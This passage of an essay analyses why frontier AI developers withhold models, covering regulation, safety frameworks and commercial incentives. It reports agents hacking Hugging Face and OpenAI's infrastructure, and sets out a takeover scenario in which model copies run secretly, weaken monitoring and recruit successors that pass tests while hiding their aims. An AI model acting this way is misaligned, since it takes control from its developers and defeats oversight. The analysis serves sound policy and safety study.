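OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, for six days in total, and gave them unusually broad access to transcripts. It chose the dates and agreed the questions. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. They could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They acknowledged making some drafting and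 redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stood by their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model keep running inside the company without its knowledge. These copies could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As staff handed over more work, the agents could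 gain control of how the company develops AI. She feared that later agents would hide their actions well enough that no one would get another warning this clear.

METR had already begun testing part of this scenario. In May 2026 the podcaster Robert Wiblin said a tester had spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining they were an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment.

Cotra's "more than 50%" is a judgement, not a measurement. The July agents never found the general cheat they were looking for, and they made little effort to hide from people. A commenter on her essay asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. Isolation is a reasonable suggestion for a hacking test, but it helps less with a model that writes the company's code, because the model needs access to the company's systems to do that job.

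### What Anthropic let METR publish

The other main evidence from 2026 is METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's internal models are improving. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing employees and studying unpublished data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

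Part of the estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. Progress has likely sped up, but how much and why are much harder to establish.

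METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most persuasive, so readers cannot check it. The redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, because helping rivals speed up could itself be dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. Readers at least know that material was redacted and whether METR's findings depended on it, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose both.

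In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That wording was defensible, but it didn't tell readers how close the figure was to two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

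In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. It concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk (METR, 2026). Both reviews found weaknesses, but METR could conduct them only because Anthropic allowed it.

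### Progress that nobody outside can see

When a model is on sale, customers, academics, journalists and competitors all test it, whether or not the developer wants them to. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such outside evidence, so outsiders learn only what the company tells them. Because Anthropic had released Fable 5, Amazon could get past its safeguards and so push Anthropic to improve them.

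Withholding models can also hide a change in the speed of progress. Discussing METR's assessment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. He thinks this interpretation no longer fits the data once the internal models are included. METR's estimate only partly supports him, because its range was wide and some methods found almost no acceleration.

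When models improve faster, the same release delay leaves the public further behind. If a developer's models improve twice as fast as before, a four-month lead over the public equals eight months of progress at the old pace. Patel expects the delay itself to grow as well, because preparing a release takes staff and computing power that the developer would rather use for the next model. Citing a leaked investor letter, he writes that Anthropic already accounts for about a third of all Claude use worldwide, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If that estimate is right, Anthropic is the largest single user of its own models.

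*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, describes an extreme version of this risk, in which rapid progress happens in secret. A developer puts a model to work on AI research before the public can use it. The model builds a more capable successor, which may inherit any flaw in the first model's aims. The developer may test the successor carefully before release, but by then it may be able to pass the tests while hiding its aims, or to influence the people who decide whether to release it. Safety work would therefore have to start before the first model is used for AI research.

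The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a model automates research at one company and builds a dangerous successor, while the public uses models that are months behind and governments do too little. The scenario shows how this could happen, but not how likely it is. It is also unproven that flaws would pass from one model to the next, since people could find and fix them. Doing so becomes harder if the model doing the research also does much of the checking.

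The public also could not count on an employee to warn them. In the discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, one commenter thought that a whistleblower would need logs of the model's research, samples of its work or a large body of internal messages to convince anyone. A frightened employee could easily leave without any of these. Such secrecy would also give a great deal of power to the few people who direct the model (discussed in a later section).

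### What a delay can buy

The main argument for delaying public release is that it limits misuse. While attackers can't use a model, defenders can repair the flaws it finds, as the partners in Project Glasswing did. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Always giving defenders a stronger model than attackers have might even be the best protection for some years. But maintaining that gap would take discipline and a lot of money, and a sudden release after a long delay could leave society less prepared than a series of smaller releases would.

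The balance also depends on the type of danger. Defending against a biological attack is probably harder than defending against a cyberattack, but a public model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders make much the same requests, so a head start for defenders is worth more.

Anthropic had good reason to wait a few months before releasing Mythos, even though an earlier release would not have caused a global catastrophe. A release in February would have given criminals a tool for attacking Firefox and other common programs before the people responsible had repaired them. According to the post, Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe, but that is too high a threshold for delaying a release.

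Waiting to release a model also avoids helping rivals, who can use a public model for their own AI research or train on its answers. Every release may therefore speed up the whole field, which the post calls perhaps the strongest argument against release. Safeguards against such use might reduce the effect, and the author guessed that the benefits of release still outweighed it. Another argument for waiting is that the developer can learn how a model behaves before outsiders use it, though the author would prefer that it learn this on work less consequential than AI research.

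All these benefits depend on what the developer does while it withholds the model. Defenders gain nothing unless they can use the model or receive its results. Safety researchers gain time only if the developer slows down the work they are trying to make safe. If it spends the four months using the model to build a stronger one, the researchers will finish checking the old model just as the new one arrives. The post tentatively recommended that nobody delay public release without also slowing development and internal use.

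## How laws and safety commitments can make internal use easier than sale

Few rules slow both the release of a model and its internal use. Kwon and Casper compared the frontier AI laws and bills of 2025 and found that they focus mostly on systems outsiders can use. If a developer must write a report, pass a test or wait for approval before it sells a model, selling becomes more expensive, but the cost of using the model internally doesn't change. The developer can avoid the extra cost by keeping the model and selling what it produces.

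How much this matters depends on how burdensome the legal duty is. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a developer could earn $500 million more from general access to a model than from its own products alone. A report that costs $5 million to write won't change its decision. A ban might, and so might a six-month wait for a licence while the model goes out of date. The effect also disappears if the developer's products trigger the same duty as the model, because the developer must comply either way. The effect therefore depends largely on whether a law counts a finished application, or a job done by the developer's own staff, as a release.

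### What triggers duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, together with a Code of Practice that companies can sign and follow to comply. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, in September 2025. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

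The first three columns of duties in this table follow Kwon and Casper's reading of the laws in January 2026. The last column is an inference from the laws' definitions.

| Law | During training | Internal use | Release | Product built on a withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment over the model's whole life, if the Act covers the model | Probably covered once the developer builds the model into a working system; untested | Detailed report on the model | Probably the same duties as release |
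| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework; security for unreleased weights | Risk review before "extensive" use; confidential quarterly summary; incident reports | Public transparency report | Unclear for an application; probably no transparency report for results alone |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, plus registration with the state | As in California | As in California | As in California |

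California and New York define deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party. Offering a general chatbot meets that definition, but supplying a list of repairs compiled by the developer's staff probably does not. A regulator could reasonably classify a scanning service either way, because the customer's code goes into the model and the customer gets an answer back, but never decides what to ask.

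Developers already often share a model's results without releasing the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had found a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anyone can read such a proof without access to the model, so publishing it would hardly count as deployment under California's definition.

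Under California's SB 53, a developer that sells only its model's results avoids one duty, publishing a transparency report. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that the developer must still publish a framework, which must cover security for unreleased weights and a review of risks before extensive internal use. The review must also consider whether a model might evade the company's own oversight, a requirement the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes to growing concern about AI systems escaping their controls.

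A developer that uses a model internally instead of selling it mostly avoids public disclosure. California's legislators chose this difference. According to a California Assembly analysis, one amendment to the bill removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements, and the state now gets a confidential summary instead. Another amendment cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is trivial for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion on the stock market in November, so the law's direct costs are unlikely to decide how anyone sells a model. Secrecy could matter more to a developer that would rather not tell rivals what its best model can do.

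New York's law has a geographical limit that could have a larger effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, says the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Even a model that large might fall outside the act if a Californian company trained and used it only in California, but selling access to New Yorkers would bring it in.

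The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a developer also does this when it builds its own model into a system that it sells or puts into service. A developer that withheld its model but sold an application built on it would therefore still have those duties.

Kwon and Casper think the same recital covers most models doing real work inside a company, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use. They may be too confident, because the recital also excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that repairs customers' code behind the scenes would still be covered, but one that only helps to design its successor is more likely to be excluded.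 European law may therefore give a developer little reason to offer its own products instead of an API, but more reason to keep a model for research alone.

### Why regulators can lose track of an internal model

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. The first is that it is unclear when internal use counts. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensive" use, which could refer to hours of use, number of staff or how much the company relies on the output. A model can gradually go from an experiment to a daily tool without anyone making a decision that has legal significance. New York's Department of Financial Services could define the term, since the amended RAISE Act gives it broad power to write rules.

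The clearest example of this gap is a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that does not comply. The bill defines deploying as releasing the model or providing access to it outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the bill's rules for years with a powerful internal system and face no enforcement unless an employee disclosed the violation or the company released the system.

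The second gap comes from rules tied to fixed dates and versions. Customers who build software on an API want the model to stay the same, so a developer releases distinct versions that a regulator can test. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model every day, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and changes throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure under the developer's own criteria. The EU's Code avoids fixed dates by requiring a new assessment when changes undermine the old safety case, but the developer judges when that has happened. In-house products may have the same problem, since a customer who buys repairs has little reason to notice or care when the developer changes the model that makes them.

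The third gap is in what regulators know. A regulator can ask for details of an internal model only if it knows that the model exists. New York's register will list developers but not their internal systems. California gets summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data. Kwon and Casper say that even in Europe, regulators mainly see a high-level framework for models that stay internal, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. That claim is hard to reconcile with their reading of recital 97. If building a model into an internal system amounts to placing it on the market, the developer should have to submit the detailed report too.

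Observers disagree about how well California can check what it receives. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, view the law more favourably, saying it relies on companies to manage risk and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. But they also say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. For internal use, ARI's description seems more accurate, because outsiders can't test the model.

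### Which company thresholds apply before release

Developers' own safety frameworks can be stricter than the law on this point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine set conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight set conditions for stopping development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set conditions for stopping both, while Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver set them only for deployment.

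OpenAI's framework distinguishes most clearly between internal use and release. When a model reaches the "High" level, the company must have suitable security while it develops the model and safeguards against misuse before it deploys it. At "Critical", it must have safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release anything. The advantage of keeping a model internal is therefore greatest at the High level, where a model used only internally mainly needs good security. In August, OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of its stricter security requirements, which shows how such safeguards can restrict internal use.

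Anthropic's policy, in the version METR examined, tied each capability threshold to stronger measures for both deployment and security. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needs strong security whether or not outsiders can prompt it, because someone could steal it. If outsiders can prompt it, it also needs safeguards against misuse.

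Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, has separate thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The company said at the time that it reviews safety before externally launching a model that has reached a relevant threshold. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments for the advanced AI research thresholds. Unlike misuse by customers, the danger from a model that speeds up AI research can arise without an external launch.

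A company can revise these promises, but SB 53 gives them some legal force by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. That helps when a framework already covers internal use, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment about internal research is harder to break than a precise one. Outsiders would have trouble detecting a breach of either.

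### The proposals of late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to regulating release alone. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. An approval rule could burden developers far more than California's transparency report, because the government could refuse or take months to decide. If "release" covered only access to the model, a developer refused approval could still run the model and sell the results.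 If it also covered products that depend on the model, the developer could not sell those results but could still use the model for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, depends less on a model's release. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models that are not for sale. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such liability could cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face, in which the main model was unreleased. Developers would then bear some of the cost of careless internal use as well as careless sales.

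Liability could still affect the choice between an API and a finished application. A developer that runs the application has more control over what the model does, so it may cause less harm. But if harm occurs, it can't pass part of the blame to an outside firm that built the product. Amodei wants courts to keep dividing responsibility by fault, and says that complying with AI regulation should not shield a company from claims. Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees that liability is vital and that it isn't enough on its own.

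Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding safety standards. Its effect on the choice between internal use and sale would depend on how the new regulator used its evaluations and its power to block models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, but would have overridden state laws. Depending on its terms, the override could have removed the duties California already imposes on internal use.

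Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, might instead make it legally even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Such a bill would reduce the incentive to keep models in-house, but only by weakening protection at release.

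The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading developers signed in September, mostly concerns how companies run themselves. It encouraged developers to let in outside evaluators, and in December the administration told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. If auditors may look at internal systems, a company can't avoid them by withholding a model. As with Anthropic's agreement with METR, the value of an audit depends heavily on what the company shows the auditor and what the auditor can publish.

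### A rule that restricts internal use

Amodei's latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would reverse part of the usual incentive to use models internally rather than sell them. It outlines legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait, for a suggested 60 to 90 days, before using it to build the next one. According to the summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), developers would also have to assess a model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally, and the government or a licensed tester could block internal training as well as releases.

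Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can start at once. The company calls this an experiment and has made no permanent commitment to it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees it as a small first step.

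Whether the wait is 14 days or 60 can change who gets a model first. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, and the company announced access for outside partners on 7 April, 42 days later. A 14-day wait starting in February would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before the partners got the model. Under a 60-day wait, the partners would have had it for more than two weeks before Anthropic could use it for capability research. A wait of that length gives a developer some reason to prepare a model for customers while its own researchers can't use it.

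The wait would be difficult to enforce. The developer would know better than anyone when training had finished and whether a model advanced the frontier. Safety and capability research also overlap, since a better way of detecting a model's mistakes can help engineers train a stronger model. Staff could continue capability research with the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. Evaluators inside the company could catch obvious violations, which may be why Amodei proposes both measures together.

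Anthropic's other voluntary steps include one that slows its internal progress and one that favors internal use over sale. It postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse. Once the 14 days are over, its researchers can use a new model to work on the next one while customers still wait.

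### Whether rules have kept a model off the market

None of the well-known cases shows a law leading a developer to withhold a model and sell its own products instead. Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight concentrates on external use, the most capable systems may stay in-house, where oversight is weakest. This is a reasonable inference from the incentives, but they give no example of a company that kept a system in-house for that reason.

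Laws and safety commitments do not explain most of the 2026 cases. Anthropic said that its safety framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and it never planned to sell Model 2. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model misbehaved in tests. Anthropic's pause in November was also its own decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) attributes it to Amodei's wish for safety and security measures to keep up with development. The government's export-control directive did force Fable 5 off the market, but it also restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, so it limited internal use too.

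OpenAI's framework offers better evidence that a rule can delay a release. The prospect of a Critical rating for Astra, and later its confirmation, led OpenAI to expand its tests and hold the model back for a time. But the framework also restricted internal work, and OpenAI then sold the model to the public. The rule gave OpenAI time for safeguards without pushing it towards selling only products.

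Companies may not give their full reasons. In August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler listed other explanations for the slowdown, such as keeping competitors out, controlling spending before going public and running short of computing power (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). At the time, the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before wide release. A developer that expected a slow or hostile review might have waited and cited only safety. Nothing public shows that this happened, but it would be hard to detect.

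The closest precedent involves an open-weight model. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2 then denied these models to companies based there but let people in the EU use products that contained them. However, Meta's main worry was whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' posts, and other firms outside the EU could still build those products. The case shows that regulation can lead a developer to withhold a model while allowing products that use it, but it doesn't show that safety duties at release have led a developer to keep the whole business for itself.

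## Commercial reasons to stop selling the best model

A developer might want to keep its best model to itself even if the model were harmless and no law made it costly to sell. Rivals push down the price of access, the computers that serve customers could do other work, and some customers build products that compete with the developer's own. The developer can also go on selling its next-best model, so by withholding the best one it gives up only the extra money that customers would have paid for it.

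### Falling prices for access

Customers can compare models easily and can often switch between them with little trouble. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. A customer with a bill that large has a strong reason to consider a cheaper model. These are anecdotes, however, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter.

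Prices are falling even without a switch. Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At that rate, a customer has to buy two-thirds more work for Anthropic to earn as much from that customer as before.

Ben Thompson of Stratechery attributes much of the pressure to stop selling the best models to distillation. In his account, Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, copy soon after release. If free alternatives become good enough, the two companies may never recover their costs. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (April 2026) concludes that the surest defence is to keep would-be copiers away from the model.

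That defence only works against copying, and rivals also catch up through their own research. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. If a lead does decay at that rate, a developer that waits four months before selling loses between a fifth and over a third of it. Withholding the model protects the lead if copying causes most of that loss, but wastes the developer's best months for selling if rivals' own research does.

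### Better uses for scarce computers

In April, Anthropic was short of computing power and had limited how much customers could use Claude at busy times. It charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, which suggested that the new model needed far more computing power. The April article argued that a restricted release let the company add customers only when it had enough computing power to serve them.

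Scarcity alone is a poor reason to withhold a model, because the developer could raise the price until demand matches supply. To justify withholding it, the developer also needs a use of its own that is worth more than the highest bid. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed what that use might be in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He estimated that a megawatt of computing power costs $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million by serving customers with it.

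Those customers may earn even more. Dylan Patel thinks the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast, makes far more from using the models than Anthropic makes from selling to it. A developer might want to do such work itself and keep the difference. But Patel also said that companies building applications on these models had captured very little of the value so far. With a margin like Anthropic's, selling access still looks like a good business.

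Research is the more serious competing use for the machines. Dylan Patel estimates that AI companies usually devote about 60% of their computing capacity to research and training and 40% to serving customers. He expects the customers' share to shrink even as each megawatt used to serve them earns more, because the companies believe a stronger model will earn more than today's sales. He thinks the shift has begun, since Anthropic kept adding computers while its revenue growth slowed, but weaker demand would have produced much the same pattern. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much of its contracted capacity it is using, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

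The company's plans fit his view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

### Customers who stay

A developer that owns the application can also keep its customers longer. PitchBook's analysts think switching costs outlast benchmark leads. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding application. Customers have built it into the systems they use to test and release software, and that work would remain in place if the model were replaced.

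Independent applications weaken this hold. Companies liked the coding tool Cursor partly because they could switch its underlying model without retraining their staff. Cursor could not offer a model it had no access to, so customers who wanted the newest one had a reason to move to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

Thompson expects developers to want usage data as well. Models improve by training on real work, and a developer sees more of that work in its own application than through another company's. He cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of use on Claude or $14,000 worth on Codex, and he thinks the companies accept this partly to get the data. When Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, it said it would not train on that data. Thompson notes that nothing would stop the company from changing its mind, and he suspects it eventually will.

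It's less clear that a developer's own applications are better. Thompson had argued that agents work best when one company builds both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model tools and directs its work. By September he was wavering (Thompson, 2026, *Frontier Overhangs*). He had built a harness himself and found it difficult but possible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also told him that a Microsoft product first built around Anthropic's Claude Cowork would move to Microsoft's own harness, which can switch between several companies' models. If outsiders can build equally good applications, a developer needs some other advantage over them, such as a model they can't use.

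### The work of a public release

Dwarkesh Patel adds that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help build the next one. The developer has to build classifiers and interfaces, set up secure versions with cloud partners, and handle publicity and legal questions, including the duties described in the previous section. It also has to train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as making slides or animated videos.

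He expects these costs to rise. He thinks models may be able to take over some white-collar jobs completely within a year or two, and that each release could then threaten another group of workers and provoke the government. Keeping the model for research would draw less attention. Investors had already seen the export-control directive force Fable 5 off the market in June. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum said afterwards, according to Fortune (2026).

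Meanwhile, Patel thinks the benefits of release fall, because a developer that expects to reach superintelligence first will earn much more from that than from a few extra months of sales. This is a good argument for a developer keeping a model for its own research, but a weaker one for selling applications instead of access to the model. An office application still needs a model that can make slides, as well as an interface, lawyers and safeguards. By selling applications, the developer mainly avoids having to support other companies' software.

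### How many rivals, and how long a lead

Whether these reasons outweigh the lost sales depends on the competition. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in the newsletter Big Technology in July 2026, argues that if one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. It argues that if several are level, access becomes cheap, and the money goes to whoever builds the best products and owns the computers to run them.

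According to the newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a narrow lead, with Chinese open-weight models close behind and Google, Meta and SpaceX willing to spend without much regard for profit. A company in that position that expects to end up competing on products anyway might keep its best model and use it to build products that nobody could match with older models. Established software companies looked vulnerable because they had ageing products and rigid organisations.

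The plan works only if the developer stays ahead of its rivals long enough to build a useful business product, which can take months, and win customers. The developer can then rely on switching costs to keep them. The runner-up can also spoil the plan by selling access to a model that is nearly as good. Outside firms would build on that model, and the runner-up would collect the revenue that the leader had turned down. Big Technology itself considered the scenario unlikely.

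Thompson made a similar prediction for a different reason. He thinks a developer that remains a supplier to software companies will become a commodity, so it has to replace them and deal with users directly. On that basis, he predicted in June that Anthropic would restrict its API in the name of safety, though he thinks its leaders believe what they say about the danger. In September he considered Amodei's call to slow AI development sincere but also convenient, because slower progress would give the developers time to deal with problems that rapid improvement had caused them.

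Events since June only partly support his view. Anthropic paused new frontier models in November, but it still sells general API access to the models already on the market.

### The choice as a calculation

A developer deciding what to do with a given amount of computing power should sell access if

R − C − L − B > P

R is the revenue from access, and C is the cost of preparing and supporting the release. L is the expected liability, meaning the chance of a disaster multiplied by what the developer would have to pay. B is the business the developer loses to customers who use the model to become rivals. P is the profit from running its own applications on the same computers, after subtracting the cost of building and selling those applications and any liability they create. The computers cost the same either way, so their cost cancels out.

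The figures in this table are invented. They are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Long lead | Narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from access (R) | 40 | 20 |
| Release costs (C) | 2 | 2 |
| Expected liability (L) | 1 | 1 |
| Business lost to customers who become rivals (B) | 3 | 8 |
| **Gain from selling access** | **34** | **9** |
| **In-house profit (P)** | **20** | **14** |
| Better choice | Sell access | Keep the model |

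When the developer's lead is narrow, customers have a close substitute, so the developer earns half as much from selling access to its model. It also loses more to customers who become rivals, because its own products now depend on having a model that others lack. Profit from in-house applications falls less, assuming that people who have adopted an application tend to stay with it.

The $1 billion liability could represent a 1% chance of a $100 billion claim. It would be zero for a harmless model, but neither answer would change. The narrow-lead answer is much more sensitive to B. If the developer lost $2 billion to new rivals instead of $8 billion, selling access would bring in $15 billion, more than the in-house profit. So a developer with a narrow lead should mostly care about what its customers do with the model. A hospital that uses it to write letters won't become a rival, but a software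 company might. The developer therefore has a reason to treat them differently, which a later section discusses.

For a dangerous model, L could be enormous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But the company also listed misbehaviour by models it uses internally as a risk, so keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the liability.

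The same calculation could compare sales with research, with P as the future profit from a better model, but nobody can estimate that profit well. A developer convinced that the first company to build superintelligence will win everything can choose a P so large that selling never looks worthwhile.

### What developers would give up

Anthropic's filings before its November flotation show how much revenue a developer could lose by turning customers away. Strauss and O'Reilly put the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, about seven times the $4.6 billion it took in during 2025. More than half of that, $17.0 billion, came in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 of them more than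 $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

More than 40% of the revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic also depends on these firms for finance and computing power. If it closed its API, it would take a popular product away from them.

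Anthropic's own applications could not easily replace that income. Earlier in 2026, PitchBook put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and growing. But the average customer who uses Claude for office work other than coding pays less than $75 a month. A million such customers would bring in under $900 million a year, less than Anthropic earned in an average week of the third quarter.

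Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the payments stretch over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) counts another $150–175 billion in estimated payments outside that total. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in contracts detailed in the first filing, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

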